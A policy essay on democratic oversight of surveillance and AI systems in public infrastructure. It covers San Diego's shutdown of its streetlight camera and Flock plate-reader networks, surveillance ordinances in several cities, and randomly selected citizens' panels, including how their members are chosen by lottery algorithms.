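San Diego has run two camera networks on its streetlights and shut down both. It bought the first before it had an ordinance. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which its Sustainability Department had proposed as a way to tell residents about traffic and available parking spaces. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recounts this history. It is a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a refugee organisation that campaigned against the cameras.

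The police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 streetlights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage, notably to investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant. They later said it had helped in hundreds of investigations over two years, according to Cities Today. A court also used footage from one streetlight to convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

Residents wanted to know who could see the footage and whether the police were watching them. Civil rights groups and technology experts formed a coalition, and by late summer 2020 the city had switched the network off. Whoever approved the purchase in 2016 could hardly have debated police surveillance, because the police didn't know about the cameras then. Under a law like Oakland's, the police would have needed a separate council vote in 2018, because a new purpose requires new approval.

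### The privacy board's objections

San Diego's city council unanimously passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance on 2 August 2022, Tamrat reported in the local newspaper Voice & Viewpoint. A new Privacy Advisory Board would review proposals before the council voted. In March 2023, the police submitted one of the first proposals, for 500 new streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers.

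San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board sent the police 111 questions. The department answered some, said that the law prohibited it from releasing certain documents, and argued that it did not have to answer everything, according to *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* (Hofer, 2023). Brian Hofer, who had led Oakland's commission, found the board's June meeting chaotic and criticised both the board and the police.

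One answer shows why the board was frustrated. Asked who would supply the devices, the department named Ubicquia, a maker of streetlight equipment, but said Ubicquia might subcontract the plate readers to another firm, which the city would disclose "as the contracting process allows" (San Diego Police Department's *Department Response to Privacy Advisory Board Questions* (2023)). The board was therefore reviewing plate readers in May without knowing who would run the database behind them. The firm turned out to be Flock Safety, whose handling of data became the main issue three years later. A review early enough to influence a purchase may come before the city can name the supplier. For a board to influence the purchase and also evaluate the supplier, an ordinance would need to require a second review once the supplier is known.

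On 22 June, the six members present from San Diego's eight-member Privacy Advisory Board voted unanimously to recommend rejection. In their draft memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, they accepted that the police were short of staff and needed to investigate crimes, but objected that the department had not supplied critical information that the ordinance required.

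San Diego's city council still approved the police department's proposal to use smart streetlights on 1 August 2023, but it had to vote separately on the contract (City of San Diego, *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight*, 2023). In November, the city's Privacy Advisory Board unanimously asked for changes to the contract, warning that it did not prohibit vendors from sharing data and gave the city no access to its data after it ended (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Smart Streetlights Update*, 2024). The council approved a five-year contract that month.

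### The vote to end the second network

The ordinance also requires the council to review every approved technology each year. In the first big test of this requirement, in December 2025, hundreds of people spoke during a session of nearly six hours, most of them against the plate readers. The council kept all 54 of the police department's use policies, 52 of them unanimously (KPBS, *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*, 2025).

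| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Privacy board: recommend the cameras and plate readers? | Rejected, 6–0 |
| August 2023 | Council: approve the cameras? | Approved, 7–2 |
| August 2023 | Council: approve the plate readers? | Approved, 6–3 |
| December 2025 | Council: keep the cameras? | Kept, 6–2 |
| December 2025 | Council: keep the plate readers? | Kept, 5–3 |
| June 2026 | Council: continue the Flock contract? | Continued, by a majority |
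| November 2026 | Council: end the system? | Ended, 7–0 |

The August 2023 counts come from OB Rag's *Majority of City Council Approves Police Surveillance Tools* (2023). Opinion on the San Diego City Council changed within about five weeks in autumn 2026. Most of the detail is in a KPBS report that PANA reposted as *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026).

In late September the ACLU's local foundation sued the city over the cameras. On 13 October Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the Flock contract several times, withdrew his support. He said families were afraid that immigration agents were using the cameras, though he did not claim to know of a case. The Nation reported that Flock denies working with the immigration agency and says its customers control their own data. Whitburn's switch gave opponents a majority, according to McWhinney's *Council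 Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (2026), but the mayor could still veto the result.

On 12 November news broke that the police had allegedly used the plate readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Another supporter, Raul Campillo, changed sides, which in theory gave opponents the six votes needed to override a veto. The next day Mayor Todd Gloria promised not to veto, though in October he had said that limiting plate readers would make "life easier for criminals". The council president moved the annual review from December to 16 November, and the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the system.

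Nearly all officers had lost access by noon the next day. Flock confirmed the following Friday that it had disconnected its services. The deadline for taking down the cameras is 1 February (Ludy, 2026, *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*).

### What the ordinance contributed in San Diego

The vote took place because the ordinance required the council to revisit the cameras every year, whether or not the mayor and police wanted it to, so opponents always had a date to work towards. The ordinance also put useful information on the record, including the board's 2023 warning about data sharing. This time residents knew that the police were using the cameras, whereas the first network had begun as a parking and traffic project.

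But the council had reached the opposite result under the same procedure in December 2025, after hearing many of the same objections. Between the two reviews, the lawsuit was filed, fear of immigration enforcement grew, and the public learned of the alleged police misuse through the press. A committee had already voted in October to end the contract, and the council could presumably have ended it without the annual review.

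Events elsewhere also suggest that local governments don't need a surveillance ordinance to drop plate readers. By 22 October, the Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that opposes warrantless use of plate readers, had listed 284 local governments that had dropped them. Even if every jurisdiction with a surveillance ordinance were on the list, they would make up less than a tenth of it. San Diego itself had no ordinance when it shut down its first network. Its ordinance probably affected when the council acted and what it knew more than what it decided, although one city isn't enough evidence to be sure.

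### Consultation before a decision, or after it

In an October 2026 paper, Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena of the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied how public bodies write about consultation, using 22 documents from Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its child welfare hotline. Detroit's police use facial recognition with a network of cameras, and Oakland has a surveillance ordinance.

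Their method, critical discourse analysis, treats wording as evidence of who has power. The authors coded each document for five things:

- whether residents appear in their own words, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all
- which words describe their contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition"
- how the institution justifies its decision
- where in the document residents' views appear
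- which claims residents made elsewhere that the document leaves out

Oakland's council may approve a technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation, so consultation must come before the decision. Allegheny County reports consultation as something it has done. Its list of frequently asked questions says that community engagement "has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and counts six project-specific meetings, but doesn't report what people said at them. According to Pandey and Saxena, the outsiders named in a separate evaluation were mostly professionals, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge, and none of the documents shows the families whom the tool scores taking part.

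Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or council approval. In September 2020, residents argued at a council meeting that a majority-Black city should not use a technology biased against Black people. The council extended the contract, and one councilmember explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned an objection to the whole system into one preference among others. They use the term "legibility trap" for the general pattern, in which institutions record the kinds of input that fit their forms, such as attendance or comments on data security, and filter out demands that they not use the system at all.

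They think Oakland partly escaped for four reasons. The law had given the council power to refuse before any particular proposal arose, the reviewing body sat outside the police, the city had to justify the technology, and the review recurred every year. San Diego's ordinance had roughly the same features, but its council still approved plate readers in 2023 and 2025, so a refusal also depends on whether councillors want one.

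The study covers three American cases chosen for their differences, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Its central comparison is between a public information sheet and a law. Laws normally set out what institutions must do, so some of the contrast may come from the type of document. The account of Detroit's 2020 meeting relies on a radio station's report, which may have left out part of the debate. Both authors coded all the documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they published no measure of how often they had agreed. Most importantly, the study's claim is about language, so it can't show that Oakland bought fewer harmful systems than Detroit did.

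### Emergencies, volunteers and missing documents

Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 requiring a public hearing and a council vote for new surveillance technology. It exempts emergencies ("exigent circumstances"), which the police define and the council approves in closed session. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned against facial recognition for years, warned that repeated extensions could let the police avoid the ordinance altogether.

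Oakland defines its exception more precisely. Staff may use unapproved technology if the police believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and at some events that attract at least 10,000 people. They must stop when the emergency or event ends and report to the commission afterwards. They must return emergency equipment within seven days unless the council approves it or grants an extension. The police still decide initially whether there is an emergency.

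The review boards are another weak point. Oakland's commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff to get information from city departments, and San Diego's board went four months in 2024 without meeting. Under a time limit like Oakland's 90 days, a board that can't meet or get answers may lose its say, and a department risks little by stalling.

Departments can also withhold information that reviewers need. In Oakland, a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office broke the ordinance by refusing to give the commission documents it had requested. San Francisco police have resisted the city's ordinance since it passed, according to ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco*, though that is an opponent's account. Axios' *San Diego police quietly signed new Flock tech deal* (2026) revealed that the city's police had signed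 a further technology deal with Flock that year without publicity. The report came a few months after councillors had asked the department to consider other suppliers.

Oakland's commission may extend the deadline for an annual report once, by up to 60 days. If the report never comes, the ordinance does not make staff switch off the system, so someone would have to sue. Oakland is also more lenient with technology that predates the ordinance, letting staff keep using it until the council votes on it.

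Even so, most residents learn more from an incomplete impact report than they otherwise would. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), an early review, found that compliance appeared to give the public more insight into technologies many residents did not know their city was using.

### The case made by police and cities

Police in San Diego, which has fewer than 1,900 officers, say they need cameras and plate readers because they are short of staff. The mayor argued in 2023 that the technology had helped to identify suspects in killings quickly. On that view, slow approval also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those whose privacy a camera invades. The 2023 proposal took nearly eight months to go from discussion to final approval, according to the City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023).

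Officials also object that the laws cover too much. In San Diego's 2025 review, councillors agreed unanimously on 52 of 54 policies, for items as varied as vehicle trackers and robots for armed police units. Residents who wanted to discuss plate readers had to do so in a meeting that covered all the policies. When Oakland revised its law in 2021, the council exempted police records and dispatch systems because it judged that they posed no significant risk to civil liberties. It also decided that staff should not have to return repeatedly for technology that already had an approved policy. Both changes seem sensible, but narrower definitions can also exclude a system that residents would have wanted to discuss.

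Another argument for the San Diego council's decision to overrule its privacy board in 2023 is that the board only advises, while voters elect councillors to weigh privacy against crime. But the board's main complaint was about missing information. A council can fairly disagree with its advisers about how to balance privacy and crime, but it can't weigh the two well without the facts that the ordinance required the police to supply.

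Gloria's view shifted, and he announced that he would not veto the result. He said San Diego had some of the strongest privacy safeguards in the country, but that "safeguards alone are not enough" once the public had lost trust in the technology.

### Atlanta's three levels

Atlanta tried to address the complaint about breadth by sorting technologies by risk. Llerena (2026) reported in *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology* that council members debated the plan on 18 November 2026, after news of technical errors and privacy concerns. The ACLU of Georgia, which wanted a stronger law, described the risk levels a few days before the final vote.

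| Level | Examples | Impact report and use policy | Public hearing and council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: routine | Cameras at city buildings, police dashboard cameras, replacement body cameras | No | No |
| II: material surveillance | Plate readers, gunshot detectors, new camera networks, some drones | Yes | No |
| III: high impact | Facial recognition, continuous tracking of individuals, AI that profiles or ranks people, major mergers of databases | Yes | Yes |

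The ACLU's proposal would have required a hearing and a vote on every surveillance contract or donation above $20,000. It would have covered far more, including some uncontroversial purchases. It would also have put reports and audit findings on a public website, whereas under the city's version people would have to file records requests to see them.

The Atlanta City Council passed its surveillance oversight ordinance on 7 December, with a public inventory of the city's surveillance technology (Toone, 2026, *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance*). The next day the ACLU of Georgia (2026) called the ordinance a missed opportunity but welcomed the council's intention to keep working on the issue.

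Much will depend on how officials sort systems into levels. Atlanta lists plate readers in level II, which needs no council vote, although a network of them that records a driver's movements for weeks looks much like continuous tracking, which is in level III. In San Diego's 2025 review, levels like these could have spared the council a vote on dozens of policies that nobody opposed. But they could also have exempted the two policies that divided the council, on streetlight cameras and plate readers, because Atlanta puts new camera networks in level II too.

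## Randomly selected citizens' panels

A citizens' panel starts with a lottery, so it can reach people who would never choose to attend a public hearing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) that it has collected more than 800 examples going back to 1971. Few of them have dealt with AI.

### A panel from start to finish

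Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a panel in spring 2026 on how its government should use AI. The county called it a civic assembly, and it followed the same stages as most panels.

A public body first writes the panel's question and hires an outside organisation to run the meetings. In Snohomish County, the idea came from news reports that city officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. The county council voted three to one in July 2025 to hold a panel, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, and the nonprofit Civic Genius ran it. The organisers' announcement, National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, gave the question as how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient", which assumes that the county should use it.

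The organisers then send invitations to randomly chosen people. Snohomish posted thousands of letters. In Australia, Canada and the United States, the first mailing usually goes to at least 10,000 people, according to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who analysed 289 panels from 1986 to 2019 for the OECD. The quality of the list matters, since an electoral roll leaves out foreign residents and anyone who hasn't registered. A utility starts with a better list than most because nearly every household is a customer. When Yarra Valley Water, a public water company in Melbourne, wanted advice on its five-year spending plan in 2017, it emailed 240,000 customers and posted letters to 5,000 addresses to reach people who were rarely online.

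In the next step, balanced selection, the organisers sort the volunteers by traits such as age, gender, neighbourhood and education, and hold a second draw to fill a set number of seats from each category. Snohomish County's panel had 29 people, among them a social worker, a retired engineer and a police officer in training, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the number at 40, roughly what the organisers had planned for. The county paid each member $500 and provided childcare.

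The members then hear evidence. In Snohomish they questioned law professors, heads of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They heard from none of the county staff who use AI, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the panel's independence. Nate Nehring, a councilmember who had sponsored the panel, thought staff should have taken part. He seems right, because members could have questioned staff as witnesses without taking direction from them. In the OECD's data, 79 per cent of panels invited experts to present, but only 35 per cent let members ask for more information or call speakers themselves.

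Facilitators run the discussion, mostly in small groups, so that confident people do not dominate it. In one Snohomish exercise, members acted out an emergency call about a heart attack to an automated operator that did not detect how serious it was. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15 per cent, while others wanted a limit nearer 5 per cent. San Francisco's transit agency set the equivalent limit for its bus cameras in a purchasing document that hardly any drivers saw.

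Finally, the members vote on recommendations. Snohomish required 80 per cent support, and 35 recommendations reached it. These included telling residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system, keeping final decisions with people, and setting up an oversight board to classify each system by risk. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments or job categories got 79 per cent, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

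The body that commissioned the panel decides how to respond officially. Members of Snohomish County's civic assembly on AI presented their report in July 2026, and the county council formally recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councilmembers have said they will consider turning the recommendations into law, but they have not promised to do so.

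Snohomish's panel was fairly ordinary in size. The most common type has 34 members on average, meets for about four days over five weeks and costs about €67,000, according to Česnulaitytė's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a chapter of the same OECD study. A full citizens' assembly, the larger and longer type that governments use for questions such as electoral reform, costs about €1.8 million. Half of the panels with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, so an ordinary panel takes at least four months, including preparation. One would have fitted into the year between San Francisco's request for AI cameras and its $55 million contract, and would have cost well under 1 per cent of that sum.

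### How the lottery fills forty seats

In a hypothetical example, a city wants 40 residents to consider AI cameras on its buses. It posts 10,000 letters, and 400 people volunteer. If the second draw picked 40 of them purely at random, each would have a 10 per cent chance. But graduates tend to answer such letters more often than other people do. In this city 30 per cent of adults have a degree, yet 240 of the 400 volunteers do, so a purely random draw would select about 24 graduates, while a representative panel would have 12.

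The organisers therefore set quotas of 12 graduates and 28 non-graduates. Each of the 240 graduates who volunteered now has a 5 per cent chance of selection, and each of the 160 non-graduates has a 17.5 per cent chance. This difference offsets the graduates' higher rate of volunteering, although it looks unfair to them. Any method that meets the quotas must give the two groups these same chances on average.

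With more than one quota, the organisers must also choose among the panels that meet them all. Suppose 30 per cent of the city's adults are under 35, so 12 of the 40 members must be under 35. The table shows very different panels that meet both quotas exactly. Each cell gives a group's number of seats and, in brackets, each volunteer's chance of getting one.

| Group | Volunteers | Lopsided | LEXIMIN | Minimax |
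|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, 35 or over | 200 | 0 (0%) | 10 (5%) | 7 (3.5%) |
| Graduates, under 35 | 40 | 12 (30%) | 2 (5%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Non-graduates, 35 or over | 120 | 28 (23%) | 18 (15%) | 21 (17.5%) |
| Non-graduates, under 35 | 40 | 0 (0%) | 10 (25%) | 7 (17.5%) |

A panel can meet its quotas for young people and for non-graduates without including any young non-graduates. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) describes this weakness in the quotas that organisers use.

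Few organisers would choose the lopsided panel deliberately, but their software could produce similarly unfair results. The older programs added members one at a time, picking at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. They usually found a valid panel, which is itself a hard computing problem, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, tested one of these programs on data from ten real panels. One panel was almost the same size as the invented one, with 404 volunteers for 40 seats and an average chance of 9.9 per cent. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.11 per cent chance, or about one in 900.

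Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, works with whole panels instead of adding one person at a time. It assigns probabilities to a set of valid panels so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel according to those probabilities. There are far too many valid panels to list, but a small collection is provably enough to achieve the fairest result. The algorithm builds this collection by repeatedly adding the panel that would improve fairness most, and stops when no panel would improve it.

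In the invented city this gives younger graduates two seats, so older and younger graduates each have a 5 per cent chance of selection. Moving a seat in either direction would push one group below that. In the real panel of 40, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from 0.11 per cent or less to 4.7 per cent. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance rose to between 26 and 65 per cent of what a perfectly equal draw would give, and the calculation never took much more than an hour on an ordinary computer. By June 2021 one British organisation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

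LEXIMIN is one of several defensible rules. It raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible but does not limit the highest, which rewards lying. A young graduate in the invented city who claimed not to have a degree would raise their chance from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses an alternative called Minimax, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible. In the example, Minimax cuts the gain from that lie to about five percentage points, but it also cuts older graduates' chance to 3.5 per cent. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow, without setting targets for individual chances.

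The choice of quotas probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. Some climate panels have also balanced members by how worried they were about climate change. A panel on AI could do the same with trust in technology, to keep enthusiasts from filling the seats. But Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė point out that such adjustments can look like an attempt to fix the result. No algorithm can select the 9,600 people in the invented city who never answered the letter, and those who distrust the city most are probably over-represented among them.

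### Electricity customers in Texas

The closest precedent for a compulsory panel on infrastructure dates from the 1990s, when Texas required electric utilities to consult the public before asking the state's Public Utility Commission for permission to build or buy new sources of power. The commission specified that the utilities consult scientific samples of people who had been given a chance to learn about the subject, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998).

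The utilities met the requirement with deliberative polls, a method that James Fishkin, a political scientist at the university, had developed. Each utility surveyed a random sample of its customers by telephone, then brought 175 to 250 of them together for a day or two. The customers read briefing papers, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Afterwards they answered the survey again in private, instead of writing joint recommendations as an ordinary citizens' panel would. A committee with members from the utility and from groups that favoured different kinds of energy had to approve the questions, the papers and the speakers.

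Eight utilities held polls between 1996 and 1998, and *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) compared participants' answers before and after they met in small groups. Basic values, such as wanting everyone to have enough electricity, hardly changed, but preferences between power sources changed a great deal. In the first poll, in Corpus Christi, the share who wanted the utility to pursue renewable energy first fell from 67 to 16 per cent. The share who put energy efficiency first rose to 46 per cent, having been 25 per cent or lower in all eight polls beforehand. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 of the small groups, think customers had realised that wind and sun could not meet the whole demand and that saving electricity was cheap.

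The customers still wanted renewables, though. The median amount they said they would pay for them on top of their monthly bill rose from between $1 and $5 to between $1.50 and $6.50, depending on the utility. For efficiency, it rose to between $1 and $3, from zero at all but one of the utilities, but people usually pay less than they say they will for either.

The utilities began to include renewable energy in their plans and spread the cost over all customers. When critics challenged one utility over a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills, it went back to the people it had polled more than a year before, and they still supported the idea. In 1999 the legislature required electricity retailers to get about 3 per cent of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003 companies had built more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity.

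It is uncertain how much of this the polls caused. Lehr and colleagues write that it would be "disingenuous" to give the polls all the credit, because Texas also had strong winds and wind projects were already competing on price with fossil fuels. Ronald Lehr was not a neutral observer, since he had moderated sessions at the polls. But there is some independent evidence that the polls affected the people in charge. Pat Wood, the commission's chairman, gave opening remarks at the first poll and watched the small groups through a window, according to Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013). He later told a newspaper, "I was not Mr. Tree Hugger", and said that surveys and travel around the state had convinced him that many consumers wanted renewable energy.

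The Texas rule shows that a regulator can require informed consultation of a random sample, and that private companies can comply. Some of the polling was wasteful, because every utility insisted on its own poll even though the results were much the same each time. For software that several utilities buy from similar vendors, such as the kind Avista uses on its meter readings, a state could reasonably accept one panel for all of them. Texas dropped the requirement, along with the rest of its planning rules, when it opened its electricity market to competition.

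### Panels on AI

The most detailed evidence on what informed members of the public think about AI decisions comes from two British citizens' juries, held in February 2019 to inform guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) describes how the jurors chose between three systems in each of four scenarios. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

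| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors wanted the most accurate system when an error could kill someone. Explanations mattered more to them in the other scenarios, where knowing the reason for a decision could help a person do better next time or help someone spot bias. They did not consider a benefits system, but they might well have treated it more like the criminal justice scenario than the stroke scenario, because a claimant who wants to contest a cut needs to know the reason for it.

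The juries also show how much a small panel's answer can depend on its members. Both heard the same witnesses and had the same facilitators, but on job applicants the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B. Even a perfectly random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 6 or 7 in the Texas polls. A 55 per cent vote on a panel this small is therefore weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, and Snohomish's 80 per cent rule is a sensible precaution.

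The organisers recruited 32 of the 36 jurors through a job website and then balanced them against the census, so people who weren't looking at job adverts had little chance of taking part. They also invented the systems' accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice, whereas a real agency might be able to buy a system that is both accurate and easy to explain.

Other panels have dealt with policy more broadly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 people in 2020 to discuss technologies such as facial recognition. Its members called for stronger legislation and an independent oversight body. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to say what they wanted from European AI policy.

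California's Engaged California programme is larger but is not yet a lottery panel. It started as a pilot after the Los Angeles fires, and in May 2026 it invited every resident to comment online on AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support as holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where AI can be used safely. Because anyone could join, the findings have the same weakness as those from an open hearing. The state planned a second phase for later in 2026, in which a smaller representative group would deliberate live, according to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate*.

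| Panel | How members joined | Subject | Did it concern an actual deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK citizens' juries, 2019 | Adverts, then balanced selection | Explaining AI decisions | No, the systems were invented |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council, 2020 | Recruited to reflect a range of people | Rules for biometric technology | No, general policy |
| Belgium, 2024 | Lottery | EU policy on AI | No, general policy |
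| Snohomish County, 2026 | Lottery | The county's use of AI | Partly, since members reviewed systems already in use |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Open to all residents | State policy on AI | No, general policy |

None of these panels was asked to say whether a particular system should go live. Snohomish came closest, but its members met after the county had already decided to buy Cora, a tool that suggests questions to emergency call operators. Organisers showed them a list of the county's AI tools, which also included Flock Safety's licence-plate readers. KNKX reported that one member, reading the list, asked why they were there if the county was already using all this. The panel could still influence how the county runs these systems, and its proposed oversight board could review later ones.

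### Whether officials act on the recommendations

The OECD's figures on how often authorities follow panels' recommendations look good. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on 55 panels. Authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of these cases, all of them in 36 per cent, and none in only six cases.

However, those 55 cases are fewer than a fifth of the panels in the collection, and an authority that ignored its panel has little reason to record what happened next. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė say that a firm conclusion needs more data. Counting recommendations also gives them all equal weight, so a city that adopted nine suggestions about signs and rejected the one about whether to have cameras would score 90 per cent.

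*Cherry-Picking Participation* (Joan Font and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Proposals that were expensive, challenged existing policy or lacked support within the municipality were much less likely to be carried out. Most of these processes were not lottery panels, so the result may not carry over exactly, but officials have no obvious reason to accept an expensive proposal more readily because its sponsors were chosen by lottery. If the pattern holds for AI, a transit agency will probably agree when a panel asks it to delete footage after a week instead of 15 days, but probably not when a panel asks for more parking officers in place of cameras.

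East Belgium, a German-speaking region with its own parliament, tries to make this kind of selective adoption harder. Since 2019 it has had a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lottery, which picks subjects and sets up a separate panel to deliberate on each. The parliament and the responsible minister must discuss the recommendations with the panel and give reasons for any they reject. The Citizens' Council then tracks the accepted recommendations.

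East Belgium's politicians can still refuse a panel's recommendations. Their duty to explain themselves resembles the one American agencies have under notice-and-comment, but it is usefully stricter because the panel members are in the room for the explanation. Most places have no such legal duty. Authorities in the OECD's data discussed recommendations face to face with members in about two-thirds of cases, and only a quarter of them went back to tell members about the official response.

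A law can also require the panel itself. *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* describes one model in which legislation requires a panel before certain kinds of public decision, much as Texas did for new power sources, and another in which residents can force a panel by collecting enough signatures. The petition model would suit AI in infrastructure fairly well, because most systems would go ahead without the expense of a panel, but residents could still force one for a contentious system, such as San Diego's plate readers, even if the police and the mayor did not want it.

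### Whether a panel can speak for people outside it

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known argument against giving panels power, most fully in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Even a well-run panel changes its members' minds, because they spend days learning and arguing. They then no longer think what the rest of the population thinks, so the panel no longer represents the public's views. Everybody else would have to obey its conclusions without having gone through the reasoning that led to them. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it incompatible with self-government, in which people can at least see why a law binds them. The shortcut in her title is the attempt to reach better decisions without the slow work of persuading the public.

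In the Corpus Christi poll, two-thirds of customers started out wanting renewables first, but only 16 per cent did after the meeting. A utility that followed the informed group would have acted against what most of its customers still believed. When the results came out, some people in Texas argued that the first survey was a better guide to how the public would react, since the public had not been at the meeting.

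Defenders of panels usually reply that panels only advise. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that some theorists want assemblies to replace legislatures, but that almost all real ones feed into ordinary policymaking. If elected officials accept a panel's advice, voters can still hold them responsible for it. This answers most of Lafont's objection, but it is less convincing when officials treat the panel's advice as settling the matter. A mayor who says "the citizens' panel approved the cameras" is asking other residents to defer in the way Lafont describes. Lafont prefers panels that prompt a wider debate or challenge a decision. If a panel publishes its reasons and the evidence it heard, other residents can dispute them.

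The case for a panel also depends on how decisions are made now, since people already defer to others about AI in shared infrastructure. In San Francisco, they deferred to the transit board and the committee that scored the bids. Unlike panel members, those officials derive their authority from elections, but only indirectly, through many steps, and few voters could have named them. An advisory panel adds to the current arrangement without removing anyone's vote.

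### Control of the question

A body that commissions a panel can often get the answer it wants by choosing the question. It also sets the budget and picks the organiser, who picks most of the experts. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes, a panel member who opposed AI, complained that facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental cost of data centres. Civic Genius's director replied that they had to concentrate on matters the county controls directly. That limit is fair, because a county cannot do much with advice about things outside its powers, but it also allows an agency to rule out the objection it least wants to hear. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own list of environmental recommendations in their spare time, and after some negotiation the organisers printed it as an appendix.

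Organisers have found partial remedies. For the British juries, an independent panel of three checked every scenario and presentation for bias. In Texas, the advisory committees included advocates of rival energy sources, who had to make sure each side's case was included but did not have to agree on a single account. Allowing members to call their own witnesses also helps. East Belgium goes furthest by letting its Citizens' Council choose the subjects, but an agency with a contract deadline could not wait for a council to pick its project.

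Timing is the more difficult problem for AI. The practitioners' guidance that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce advises against panels on questions that need only a yes or no, or for which somebody has already chosen a specific solution. A vote on a finished contract fits both descriptions. If San Francisco had convened a panel in November 2026, its members could have endorsed or rejected the Hayden AI cameras, and would have had little use for four days of evidence. A panel a year earlier, before the request for bids, could have used that time to compare the cameras with the alternatives and propose limits for the contract.

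## How organised interests shape the outcome

Hearings, written consultations and council meetings, unlike citizens' panels, are open to anyone, which in practice favours organised interests that can pay people to take part.

### Why vendors take part and residents stay at home

The economist Mancur Olson explained the imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a decision brings a large gain to a few people and spreads the loss over many, each of the few has good reason to spend money influencing it, while hardly anyone among the many loses enough to bother. Each person also knows that they will share the benefit if others fight and win, so most people leave it to someone else.

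In an invented example, a city of one million people is about to buy AI cameras for $30 million. Another system would do the job equally well for $24 million, so the contract wastes $6 million, or $6 per resident. The vendor expects a profit of $3 million, so spending $200,000 on lobbyists and technical staff is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by seven percentage points. A resident who gives up an evening they value at $40 to speak against the contract would lose more than they saved, even if their speech were certain to stop it. If every resident gave a dollar, they could outspend the vendor five to one, but each would save $6 from a successful campaign whether or not they had given. Only the vendor takes part in the decision, although the residents together lose twice what it gains.

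In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" it covers and run mainly for that industry's benefit (quoted in Walters 2019, *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*). On this view firms may welcome regulation, since a licence or a costly test keeps competitors out. A large AI vendor might not mind a certification rule that its smaller rivals could not afford to meet.

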